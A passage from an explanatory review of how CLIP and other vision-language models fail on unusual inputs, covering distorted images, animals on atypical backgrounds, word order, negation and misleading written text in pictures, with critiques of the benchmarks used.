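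One large model, trained on LAION-2B and then on ImageNet, classified 99.8% of undistorted pictures correctly. Averaged over five strengths of distortion, its accuracy was 88.2% with a checkerboard of light and dark squares, 45.2% with the mosaic and 24.6% with stickers. Nineteen people took the same test in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture, and often did no better. The best models clearly beat the best person on three of the distortions and were about level on the other three, although people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines.

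These results suggest that large models can handle some images that don't closely resemble their training data. But the images tested were distorted photographs, which keep some of their original colour and texture, while line drawings have neither. Li and colleagues also compared which pictures people and models got wrong. The models scored between 0 and 0.4 on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means identical mistakes. So a person finding a picture easy is only limited evidence that a model will get it right.

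The billion-picture question may rarely arise in practice for sketches. If LAION-2B has the same share of renditions as the part that Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues examined, it contains at least 160 million of them. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, a study from June 2026, still uses ImageNet-Sketch to represent a strong shift of style. The shift is strong for a classifier trained on ImageNet, but a CLIP model trained on the open web has had millions of drawings to learn from. A high score on that test is therefore not evidence that the model can interpret kinds of pictures that are missing from the web.

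## Animals photographed against unusual backgrounds

An ordinary photograph can also be unfamiliar to CLIP, for example if it shows a polar bear on grass. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual ImageNet variants test such cases poorly, because researchers designed them around the weaknesses of classifiers trained on ImageNet. CLIP learned from different pictures and may have picked up different spurious features. Wang, Lin and colleagues built CounterAnimal, a test set of animal photographs, to look for these features.

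### Building CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues took animal names from ImageNet's classes and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They removed photographs that were mislabelled, had damaged pixels, showed several kinds of animal, or showed an animal that was mostly hidden or too small in the frame. They then labelled the backgrounds of the remaining photographs by hand, using 14 categories such as snow, grass, water, sky and "human" (a beetle on somebody's hand, for example).

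Wang and colleagues did the final sorting with a CLIP model that had a fairly small image encoder, ViT-B/32, and was trained on LAION-400M. They ran it on the photographs with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible labels and compared its accuracy across the backgrounds of each animal. If accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points, they kept the animal. They labeled its photographs with the highest-accuracy background "easy" and those with the lowest-accuracy background "hard". This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

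The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Average accuracy across the 45 animals fell from 67.1% to 37.0%, a gap of 30 points. A large gap was expected because the groups had been chosen using this model. The 20 other CLIP models in the main comparison were not used to choose the groups, but their gaps still ranged from about 9 to 24 points.

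Wang and colleagues also checked whether the hard backgrounds were rare on the web. They searched LAION-5B, a larger collection, for the 100 pictures closest to each animal's name and counted the backgrounds. Polar bears appeared on snow 17 times and on grass once. The easy background was more common for roughly four in five of the animals. Two of the exceptions were the ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, and the Arctic fox, which appeared slightly more often on grass than on snow. Both species usually turn white in winter and brown or grey in summer, so a photograph on grass tends to show a differently coloured animal as well as a different background. The selecting model's accuracy on Arctic foxes was 41 points lower on grass than on snow, and the change in coat colour may explain part of that drop.

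### Model size, training data and the contrastive loss

Larger models had smaller gaps. Among CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, the gap was 20.0 points for ViT-B/16, 16.0 for the larger ViT-L/14 and 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14, the largest. More data helped much less. ViT-B/16's gap shrank only from 20.9 to 20.0 points when it was trained on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, even though LAION-2B has about five times as many pictures. Stricter filtering helped more, with a gap of 9.4 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on the carefully filtered DataComp-1B. This fits the earlier finding that CLIP's robustness depends more on which pictures it learns from than on how many.

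A gap in percentage points can mislead when models differ in overall accuracy. On an easier version of the test with 20 possible labels, the generative model LLaVA-1.5 fell from 40.1% to 30.1%, while OpenAI's ViT-L/14 CLIP fell from 86.4% to 72.1%. LLaVA's drop was smaller in points, but its accuracy fell by a quarter, compared with a sixth for CLIP. Wang and colleagues also compared the CLIP models by effective robustness and still found benefits from size and filtering.

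They back these results with a mathematical argument that the contrastive loss gives no protection against spurious features. It reduces a picture to two numbers, one for the object and one for the background. The class y is +1 or −1. The object feature has average y and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{inv}}$. The background feature has average $\mu_{\text{spu}}a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{spu}}$, where a is also +1 or −1 and equals y with probability p. In the training data p is close to 1, so the background nearly always matches the class. Two linear encoders then learn from a simplified contrastive loss. On pictures whose background contradicts the class, the error rate is at least about 1 − Φ(κ), where Φ(κ) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below κ and

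$$\kappa=\frac{(1+\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2)-(2\mu_{\text{spu}}\,p-1)}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2)^2\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2+(2\mu_{\text{spu}}\,p-1)^2\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2}}$$

The first bracket in the numerator is the object's pull towards the right label, and the second is the background's pull towards the wrong one. If $\sigma_{\text{inv}}=1$, $\sigma_{\text{spu}}=0.5$, $\mu_{\text{spu}}=2$ and p is very close to 1, then κ = (2 − 3)/2.5 = −0.4, and the model gets at least 66% of these pictures wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing.

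The theorem assumes that the background feature is both stronger and less noisy than the object feature, so it is unsurprising that the model relies on the background. The theorem can't establish how often real photographs meet this assumption, but it does show that the contrastive loss will not by itself teach a model to ignore such a cue. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on nine classes of object, each of which had its own background colour in 80% of the training pictures, and found that the contrastive loss gave no meaningful gain in robustness over ordinary training with labels, even when the captions named the background colour.

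### Letting a model choose its own test

On CounterAnimal, unusual backgrounds reportedly reduce the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers less than that of CLIP. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet had a gap of 10.0 points, while CLIP models with the same encoder design had gaps of 14.4 to 20.9. But the results changed when Wang and colleagues repeated the whole selection with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet instead of the CLIP model.

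| Model | Training data | Gap when CLIP picked the groups | Gap when ResNet-50 picked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (picked the first groups) | LAION-400M | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| ResNet-50 (picked the second groups) | ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 13.6 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |

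Their explanation is that the two kinds of model learned different spurious features from different data. This is plausible, since ResNet-101 had no part in the second selection and its gap still grew by 9 points. But we cannot tell from CounterAnimal which kind of model relies more on backgrounds in general, because the ImageNet models appear more robust on one selection and lose that advantage on the other.

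Selecting by accuracy inflates the gap even if backgrounds make no difference. Suppose a model recognises some animal 70% of the time on every background, and there are five backgrounds with 100 photographs each. The measured accuracies will vary by chance around 70%, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and the best and worst of the five will differ by nearly 11 points on average. The animal would usually pass the 5-point threshold and enter the test set with a gap that would disappear on new photographs. Testing a different model on the same photographs removes only part of this inflation, because a blurred or half-hidden animal is hard for most models to recognise.

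CounterAnimal provides direct evidence of such inflation. Wang and colleagues used a single template, "A photo of", during selection. When they averaged 80 templates instead, the gap for the model used for selection fell from 30.2 to 23.5 points, and they concluded that their procedure had mainly overfitted to the wording. A cleaner design would choose the groups using half of the photographs and measure the gap on the other half. This would remove the effect of luck but not any real differences in pose, distance or plumage between the two groups.

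### How much of the gap comes from the background

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to find out which part of each picture was responsible for CLIP's mistakes. They sorted the patch vectors from CLIP's image encoder into seven clusters, so that patches of water, say, fell into one cluster and patches of feathers into another. They then stopped the encoder from using one cluster at a time and measured how far the cosine between the picture and the predicted label fell. If $s$ is the original cosine and $s_k$ the cosine without cluster k, the importance of the cluster is

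$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

This gives a map of the regions that supported the prediction. A separate program outlined the animal, and a mistake counted as background-driven if the map overlapped more with the background than with the animal. For the remaining mistakes, GPT-4o judged from the names whether the true and predicted classes look alike, as a jaguar and a cheetah do.

CLIP ViT-B/16 mislabelled 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, a gap of 14.5 percentage points. The background caused only 6.2% of the mistakes in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group, or about 2.0 and 3.4 mistakes per hundred photographs, so it accounts for about 1.4 points of the gap. Confusions between similar-looking classes made up 60.4% of mistakes across the dataset. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a fall in accuracy is a poor measure of reliance on backgrounds. They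 add that correct answers can also come from the background, as when CLIP recognised a water ouzel, a small river bird, by the water around it.

Their method probably undercounts the background's influence, though, because it maps what supported the wrong label and misses any support that the right label lost. For example, if snow adds 0.03 to the cosine similarity for "polar bear", that label might beat "brown bear" by 0.30 to 0.28 on snow but lose by 0.27 to 0.28 on grass. The map for "brown bear" will cover the bear, so the method will count the mistake as a confusion between similar species, even though the model would have answered correctly on snow.

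Removing the background from both groups avoids this problem. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) used a segmentation program to cut out the objects in each CounterAnimal photograph, put each on plain grey and cropped the picture around it. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap fell from 15.0 points to 8.5, but it should have disappeared if backgrounds caused all of it. The researchers had used the true label to decide which cut-out showed the animal, which could have distorted the result, but choosing by the models' confidence gave a similar gap of 8.8 points.

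So a little over two-fifths of this model's gap disappeared when the background was removed. The rest must come mostly from the animals themselves or how people photographed them. For example, a flamingo against the sky is usually flying, while one in water is usually standing. Two-fifths may overstate the background's effect, because cropping also makes a small animal fill more of the picture. In a second test, Rubinstein and colleagues left the background in place and gave the animal's outline to AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts an outline of the region to attend to. The gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This result is weaker evidence about the cause, since the background could still influence the answer. *SwordBench*, a benchmark from May 2026, takes the CounterAnimal gap as a sign that CLIP relies partly on the background, which fits these results.

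Rubinstein and colleagues also tested CLIP on Waterbirds, an older test set designed to vary only the background. Its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water, so that the same kind of bird appears in both. Results are usually reported as worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird type and background. Cutting the birds out of these composite images raised this accuracy for CLIP ViT-L/14 from 83.6% to 96.0%. However, the method used the true label to choose the cut-out that best fit the right answer, which makes success much easier when there are only two possible answers. Without the label, accuracy reached only 86.8%.

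### New backgrounds for the same objects

Agarwal and colleagues built a controlled test, COVAR, whose results at first seem to contradict their criticism. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model, Emu2, to place each object in 20 settings, including a snowy landscape, a railway track, a living room and a calm ocean. CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 percentage points less accurate on the resulting 33,000 pictures than on the original photographs.

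Losses for individual classes varied widely around this average. According to the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter*, chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes were among the classes that lost little or nothing, while alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels lost more than 50 points each. Some settings also made particular labels more likely. The model often labelled pictures with railway tracks as locomotives or freight cars, and it labelled a spider on a beach as a crab.

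CLIP ViT-B/16 mislabelled 47.8% of the edited pictures, and the masking method attributed 15.6% of those mistakes to the background. Those mistakes make up about 7.5% of all the edited pictures, less than a third of the 23.8-point loss. Agarwal and colleagues meant to change only the background, so either the masking method misses much of the background's influence, as the polar bear example suggests, or the editing made the objects harder to recognise.

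The new background and the editing itself could both affect a model's performance. Emu2 had instructions to leave the object intact, and people who rated the results gave object preservation 4.86 out of 5. However, editing can still alter texture or edges in ways that people don't notice but that affect a model. Comparing the edited pictures with unedited photographs cannot separate the two effects. Using Emu2 to give each animal a different background of its usual kind would measure the effect of editing alone.

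*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) controls for the effects of editing itself. For Waterbirds, it pastes each bird onto another background of the same type as well as onto one of the opposite type. For photographs of everyday scenes, it uses "placebo" edits, which repaint a patch of background and leave every labelled object alone. The paper also tests whether models still report erased objects because of the surroundings, using 100 edited photographs. A detection program still found the object in 20 of them, perhaps because of a shadow or other trace. Excluding those 20 lowered the average measure of reliance on context across 30 models from 0.274 to 0.228.

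COVAR also uses much stranger combinations than CounterAnimal, such as dishwashers in the ocean and elephants in the clouds. A polar bear on grass, as in CounterAnimal, is uncommon but real. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that object recognition declines steadily as the background becomes less related to the object. A large loss on COVAR is therefore compatible with backgrounds having a modest effect in CounterAnimal. For photographs that a wildlife camera or a tourist might take, the background-removal test is the better guide, and it suggests an effect of a few points for a large CLIP model.

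The background also matters more when the object takes up less of the image. When Agarwal and colleagues extended the scene around the object, the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the share of its mistakes due to the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. Showing the object from a new viewpoint lowered accuracy almost as much, to 26.1%, but the share of mistakes due to the background hardly changed. Among the 18 models they tested, larger ones were generally more accurate, but the background caused about as large a share of their mistakes as it did for smaller models.

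### Generative models and SpuriVerse

Generative models can also identify objects better without the background. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), LLaVA named 71% of objects correctly with the rest of the scene masked and 62% with the full scene visible, while another model, InternVL, did better with the background. These models answer many kinds of question, and an animal's habitat is only one of many cues that could mislead them.

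Yang, Lee and colleagues, in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), started from a model's mistakes instead of guessing which cues to test. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from existing benchmarks and collected the 11,225 it got wrong. GPT-4o then flagged 1,717 of these as likely results of a spurious feature and proposed what the feature was, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them. One example is a picture of a person holding an umbrella in sunshine, which could lead a model to answer that it is raining.

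To test each proposed cause, the team generated ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it, keeping the right answer the same. They kept a case if at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate with the feature present. This left 124 spurious correlations, each with its original photograph and ten synthetic pictures. In about a third of them, a commonly associated object misled the model, as when ski poles led it to answer that a walking person was skiing. In slightly more cases, the model relied on whatever stood out most.

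A model can pass the 30-point rule by chance because each set has only ten pictures. A model with a true accuracy of 50% on both sets would pass about 13% of the time. With three such models, at least one would pass about a third of the time if their results were independent. Some of the 124 correlations may therefore be due to chance, although the human review makes this less likely.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models. The newest were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, so the scores do not describe the models of late 2026.

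| Model | Original photographs | Synthetic pictures with the misleading feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than random guessing on the original photographs, and the best scored 35.0%. Like CounterAnimal, this set exaggerates the problem, because it contains only photographs that GPT-4o had got wrong. GPT-4o came last on those photographs but third on the synthetic pictures, which are fairer to it. Even on the synthetic pictures, o4-mini scored 33 points lower than on ordinary questions. That may be partly because these questions were harder, since the ordinary ones were drawn at random from the source benchmarks. A better test would compare the same questions with and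 without the misleading feature, a comparison the team used to select the cases.

Warning the models about misleading features improved their scores. When the prompt told GPT-4o to list possible misleading features and then answer without relying on them, its score on the original photographs rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, while its score on ordinary questions fell by only 2 points. Asking it to reason step by step without the warning raised its score on the photographs only to 25.0%.

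Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on synthetic pictures for most of the correlations and tested it on the others. Its accuracy on the original photographs rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Mixing ordinary questions into the training reduced both the gain and the loss, with accuracy at 64.8% on the photographs and 74.5% on ordinary questions.

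Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned a general skill of avoiding shortcuts and attending to the whole scene. It may also have learned a cruder habit of distrusting the most obvious choice, which could have improved its results in training because every synthetic picture there contained a feature that pointed to a wrong answer. That habit would lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious choice is usually right, and this model's accuracy on them did fall.

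## Word order, negation and written text in the picture

CLIP scores a caption by the cosine between its embedding and the picture's. In most of the tests so far, the competing captions differed in a noun, such as "polar bear" and "brown bear". Captions can also differ only in word order, like "a dog chasing a man" and "a man chasing a dog", or only in the word "no". A model that mainly registers which things a caption mentions will give such captions almost the same score.

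### Two captions with the same words

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, built a test from pairs like these. Four experts wrote captions that use the same words in a different order and found a photograph for each. One pair is "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The test has 400 such examples, each with two captions and two pictures, and the model scores all four pairings. Suppose it gives these cosines:

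| Caption | Picture of plants around a bulb | Picture of a bulb around plants |
|---|---|---|
| "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" | 0.29 | 0.34 |

To get the text score, a model must rate the right caption above the wrong one for each picture. The model does this here, by 0.30 to 0.29 for one picture and 0.34 to 0.33 for the other. To get the image score, it must rate the right picture above the wrong one for each caption. It fails because it rates the first caption's match with the wrong picture at 0.33 and with the right picture at 0.30. The group score requires both, so the model fails that too.

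A model that assigned scores at random would get 25% for text, 25% for images and 16.7% for groups. The group figure is one in six because the two correct pairings must receive the two highest of the four scores, and there are six ways to pick two from four. CLIP got 30.75% for text, 10.5% for images and 8% for groups. People recruited online got 89.5%, 88.5% and 85.5%.

CLIP can have a group score below chance even if its scores contain more information about the pictures than random scores do. If word order barely changes a caption's embedding, whichever picture shows plants and bulbs more plainly will win for both captions, and the model will fail the group. Random scores pass more often because they don't consistently favour the same picture for both captions.

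Winoground tests more than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples needed complex reasoning and 12.5% contained unusual text. On 26 mostly short pairs, such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", CLIP's text score was 81%, compared with 77% for people. In those pairs, the reordering often changes what the words mean, and therefore what the picture contains.

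*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much larger test, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), with more than 50,000 cases. In some, the model must choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Others swap two adjectives, so the model must choose between a caption about a crouched cat and an open door and one about an open cat and a crouched door. Guessing gets half of these right. CLIP got 62% on attributes, 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs. BLIP, another image-text model of the time, reached 88% on attributes but only 56% on verbs.

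### Why training permits it, and tests that need no picture

Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of every caption in two standard collections and used the scrambled captions to search for the matching photographs. Most models found nearly as many matches as with the original captions. Cutting the photographs into pieces and shuffling the pieces also lowered their scores only slightly. A model can usually pick the right photograph out of thousands from a few of its contents, such as a horse, grass and a fence.

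Training with the contrastive loss involves the same kind of task. Even a large batch almost never contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so a model can reduce its loss without learning what word order means. To address this, Yuksekgonul and colleagues added reordered captions to each batch as wrong answers, along with very similar pictures. The resulting model, NegCLIP, did much better on ARO.

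Part of that improvement came from a flaw in the test. "The grass is eating the horse" is wrong for practically any photograph, and nobody needs to see one to reject it. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, gave ARO and similar tests to two programs that read only the captions. One rates how plausible a sentence is and the other how grammatical. On 9 of 10 tasks, these text-only programs beat the best of 17 CLIP models. A model trained on scrambled captions may therefore have learned to avoid odd sentences. (This trick fails on Winoground, where each caption is right for one of the pictures. A program that ignores the picture prefers the same caption both times.)

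To build a replacement, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write wrong captions that were fluent and sensible, and checked by hand that they were wrong. For each example, they computed how much more plausible and grammatical the right caption was than the wrong one. They then discarded examples until each one that favored the right caption was matched by another that favored the wrong caption. In the 7,512 examples that remain, choosing the more plausible or more grammatical caption is no better than guessing. The balancing covers only those two properties, so other clues in the wording could remain. On this test, the gains from training with reordered captions were much smaller, and they concluded that earlier work had hugely overestimated those gains.

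### What the comparison loses

CLIP may fail because its encoders never record which colour belongs to which object (attribute binding), or because the cosine similarity doesn't use that information. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, distinguished between these possibilities using computer-generated scenes of two coloured shapes. CLIP chose correctly between a caption like "red cube and blue sphere" and the same caption with the colours swapped 58% of the time.

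They then looked at each encoder alone. For each shape, they trained a linear classifier, a simple formula that weights the numbers in an embedding, to predict the shape's colour from eight possibilities. On combinations of colour and shape not used in training, the classifiers were right 96% of the time with picture embeddings and 100% with caption embeddings.

Chance accuracy is 12%, but a fair baseline is higher because knowing which colours appear anywhere in the scene also helps. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a pair of encoders to recognise colours without tying them to shapes, and the same classifiers still got 66% from their pictures and 85% from their captions. CLIP scored clearly higher on both, though its accuracy on pictures fell from about 90% with two objects to around 60% with many.

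If each encoder records binding in its own way, a simple conversion between the two might restore it. Instead of the usual product $u\cdot v$ of a picture embedding and a caption embedding, the researchers used

$$u\cdot (A v),$$

where A is a square matrix that they trained with swapped captions while leaving both encoders unchanged. On the coloured shapes, accuracy rose from 58% to 95%. They also tried it on photographs, training both the matrix and NegCLIP on COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes.

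| Test | Chance | CLIP | NegCLIP | CLIP with the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, word order in COCO captions | 20% | 48% | 86% | 81% |
| ARO, relations | 50% | 63% | 81% | 82% |
| ARO, attributes | 50% | 63% | 71% | 69% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 50% | 62% | 75% | 74% |
| SugarCrepe, replaced words | 50% | 80% | 85% | 82% |

The matrix has about 262,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 151 million in NegCLIP, and it gets most of the same benefit. This is good evidence that much of the information was already in CLIP. But the matrix works far less well on photographs than on coloured shapes, where the result was near-perfect, and SugarCrepe is itself built on COCO. With a matrix trained on a different collection, accuracy on swapped words rose only from 62% to 68%, and accuracy on replaced words did not rise. The matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at naming single objects.

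A generative model doesn't compute this cosine, so it could in principle use any information in the picture vectors, but it may not. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings to detect a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, and it was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects. In earlier work on the same kind of task, LLaVA-1.5 did poorly, although it uses a CLIP encoder.

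### A more lenient way to score

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that Winoground's group score understates what models can do. They propose comparing the total scores of the two ways to match each caption with a different picture. In the lightbulb example, the right pairing totals 0.30 + 0.34 = 0.64 and the wrong one 0.33 + 0.29 = 0.62, so the model passes under this method. The second picture's general advantage cancels out because that picture appears once in each total.

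| Model | Original group score | Matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 16.7% | 50% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 7.3% | 60.0% |
| SigLIP B/16 | 10.3% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.8% | 91.4% |

CLIP's score rose from 7% to 60%, but guessing now gets 50%. The new score shows that CLIP's embeddings carry only a little information about word order.

Zhu and colleagues present GPT-4.1's 91.4% as the first result above the human 85.5%. The comparison is unfair because Thrush's team scored people under the original rule. Any example that passes the original rule also passes the new one, so the human score under the new rule would be the same or higher. The new rule also requires knowing that each caption belongs to exactly one of two pictures, so it doesn't apply when a person checks one photograph against one caption.

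The researchers also had models train themselves on the test without seeing the right answers. The model pairs captions with pictures, trains on the pairings with the widest margins, and repeats this with a lower threshold. SigLIP's score rose from 67% to 72.5%. The method also helped on tests with a single picture and several captions. The two scoring rules are identical on those tests, so the scoring rule cannot explain all of the gains.

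For generative models, GPT-4.1's 69.8% under the original rule is the more informative figure. Zhu and colleagues obtained it from the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether a caption describes a picture. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, scored far above CLIP on the same examples. But SmolVLM, a generative model with only 256 million parameters, got 7.3%, the same as CLIP, so being generative does not guarantee a higher score.

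### Captions with "no" and "not"

Negation changes a caption's meaning even more than word order does. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle negation using NegBench, a set of about 79,000 examples drawn from photographs, videos and chest X-rays. For each picture, they took objects that were present, had a language model suggest likely objects that were absent, and wrote captions about both.

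In one task, the model searches for a picture that matches a query such as "a beach with no people". CLIP put the right COCO picture among its first five results for 54.8% of ordinary captions and 48.0% of captions with a negated object added. The drop was larger on generated pictures that came in pairs, one with a certain object and one without. NegCLIP dropped 23 points on these pictures, and ConCLIP, a model trained specifically on negation, dropped 18.

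In the other task, the model chooses one of four descriptions of an image. For a photograph of a dog on a sofa, with no cat, the right answer might be "This image does not include a cat", and one of the wrong answers "This image does not include a dog". A model that ignores "not" treats these as captions about a cat and a dog, and picks the one about the dog. CLIP's results roughly fit this pattern. On one set of photographs, it got 82% of the questions right when the correct answer was a plain statement and 3% when it was a negated one. Guessing would get 25%. Larger CLIP models and newer designs such as SigLIP did no better overall.

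Alhamoud and colleagues also compared the embeddings of captions with and without "not". CLIP's embeddings of the two kinds largely overlapped. ConCLIP separated them, but it put all negated captions in nearly the same place, so "not a dog" and "not a cat" became hard to tell apart.

A railway safety system might use CLIP to compare camera pictures with two captions, "a person on the track" and "no person on the track". When someone is lying there, both captions mention a person and a track, so a tiny difference in cosine similarity decides between them. If the second caption scores higher, the system reports a clear track while a person is on it. It may also give that answer a high percentage, because the softmax magnifies small gaps. This is worse than confusing two breeds of dog, because the answer is the opposite of the truth. The same problem occurs in medicine. When two medical image-text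 models had to decide whether an X-ray did or did "not" show a lung opacity, their accuracy was 15.8% and 33.2% lower than on a similar question without negation.

Training on negated captions helps, though less than the headline figures suggest. Alhamoud and colleagues created about 30 million captions with negated objects for pictures in CC12M, a collection of web images, and another 40 million captions in the form of multiple-choice questions.

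| CLIP's further training | Ordinary search | Search with negation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| CC12M, original captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| CC12M, negated captions | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| CC12M, negated captions and questions | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Search with negation improved by 9.8 points, but training on the same collection with its original captions gave a 6.5-point improvement. The negated captions almost closed the gap between search with and without negation. A model could achieve this by ignoring the negated part of a caption, because the rest usually identifies the picture. The multiple-choice task is harder to pass this way, and the best version still got nearly half of the questions wrong after training on questions of the same form.

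Researchers disagree about what causes the remaining errors. Alhamoud and colleagues blame the training data, since people rarely write captions about what a picture lacks. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that the way models compare pictures with text is also responsible. This is plausible, because "no dog" is true of most pictures, including those of kitchens and bicycles. Its embedding would have to lie close to those of a huge variety of pictures that have nothing else in common, and more data of the same kind may not fix that.

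Generative models have trouble with negation too. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 vision-language models with multiple-choice questions and found marked weaknesses. As models grew, performance first fell and then recovered, so a result from a small model is a poor guide to a large one.

It is harder to notice an absence without being asked about it. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding*, collected 12,118 pictures of hazardous scenes with captions that list only what is missing, such as the guard on an angle grinder or a worker's face shield. They report that current generative models do poorly at writing such captions, which requires knowing what ought to be there as well as understanding "no". Some of the expected answers are debatable, since a fire extinguisher listed as missing may be just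 outside the frame. The automatic grading also relies partly on another generative model, which can make mistakes.

### Written text that overrides the object

In the best-known mistake of this kind, CLIP classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) credits Goh and colleagues with discovering that CLIP could classify a labelled object as whatever its label said. The paper also cites a later benchmark of 99 vision-language models, in which misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

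A person shown an apple with a note reading "iPod" sees an apple with a note on it. CLIP encodes both the fruit and the word in one embedding, which is close to the embedding of the caption "an iPod" because the picture contains that word. CLIP probably learns this from web pictures, where the text on a packet, poster or book cover often repeats the caption. Reading that text is then an easy way to find the right caption during training.

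Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for the parts of CLIP's embeddings behind this and other mistakes. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few components from a large stock, in this case at most 64 out of 30,000. Many of the components correspond to something recognisable, such as clip art, watermarks or car logos. To estimate how much component j contributes to the cosine y between a picture and a caption, they multiplied its strength $a_j$ by the rate at which y changes with it:

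$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

This approximates how far the cosine would fall if the component were switched off. For each ImageNet class, they recorded how much each component usually contributes on pictures of that class. They then searched for pictures of other things that still scored highly for the class, and flagged any component whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its usual level. After checking the flagged components by hand, they identified more than 220 failure cases of four types.

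| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compound names | 78 | "Egyptian cat" |
| Words with several meanings | 76 | "crane" |
| Spurious correlations | 57 | Something that often accompanies the object |
| Written text | 21 | A word in the picture that resembles the class name |

The counts depend on ImageNet's class names and on how many of its pictures contain writing, so they do not show how common each type is in practice. The 21 cases are therefore not evidence that written text is a minor problem.

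Better wording helped with some types of failure. Dreyer and colleagues measured how often a true picture of the class outranks a misleading one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fuller class descriptions placed in ordinary sentences raised this score by 0.15 for ambiguous words, such as "crane", and by 0.12 for written text. They raised it by only about 0.06 for compound names and not at all for spurious correlations, such as CLIP's association of bears with snowy backgrounds.

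Generative models can inherit the weakness from their image encoders. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, small units that move information between parts of the picture, and identified those that respond mainly to writing. When they replaced the output of those heads with zeros in the encoders of several generative models, the models answered more questions correctly about pictures containing misleading text. Because they changed only the encoder, this is fairly direct evidence that part of the problem arises there, before the language model receives anything.

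Models often need to read the text on things like road signs and medicine bottles, so removing that ability would be a poor general solution. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that receives an instruction together with the picture. When told to ignore writing, it recognised the objects more reliably, and with a different instruction it could report the text instead. CLIP's image encoder receives no instruction, so it can't adapt its embedding to whether the user cares about the apple or the label.

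## Describing scenes of complex social behaviour

Describing what is happening in a picture often requires a generative model to consider several things together. A boy, a nurse and a needle suggest a vaccination, although none of them would do so alone. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, had nine models describe such scenes. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that recent models interpret context well.

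### Film frames and ordinary photographs

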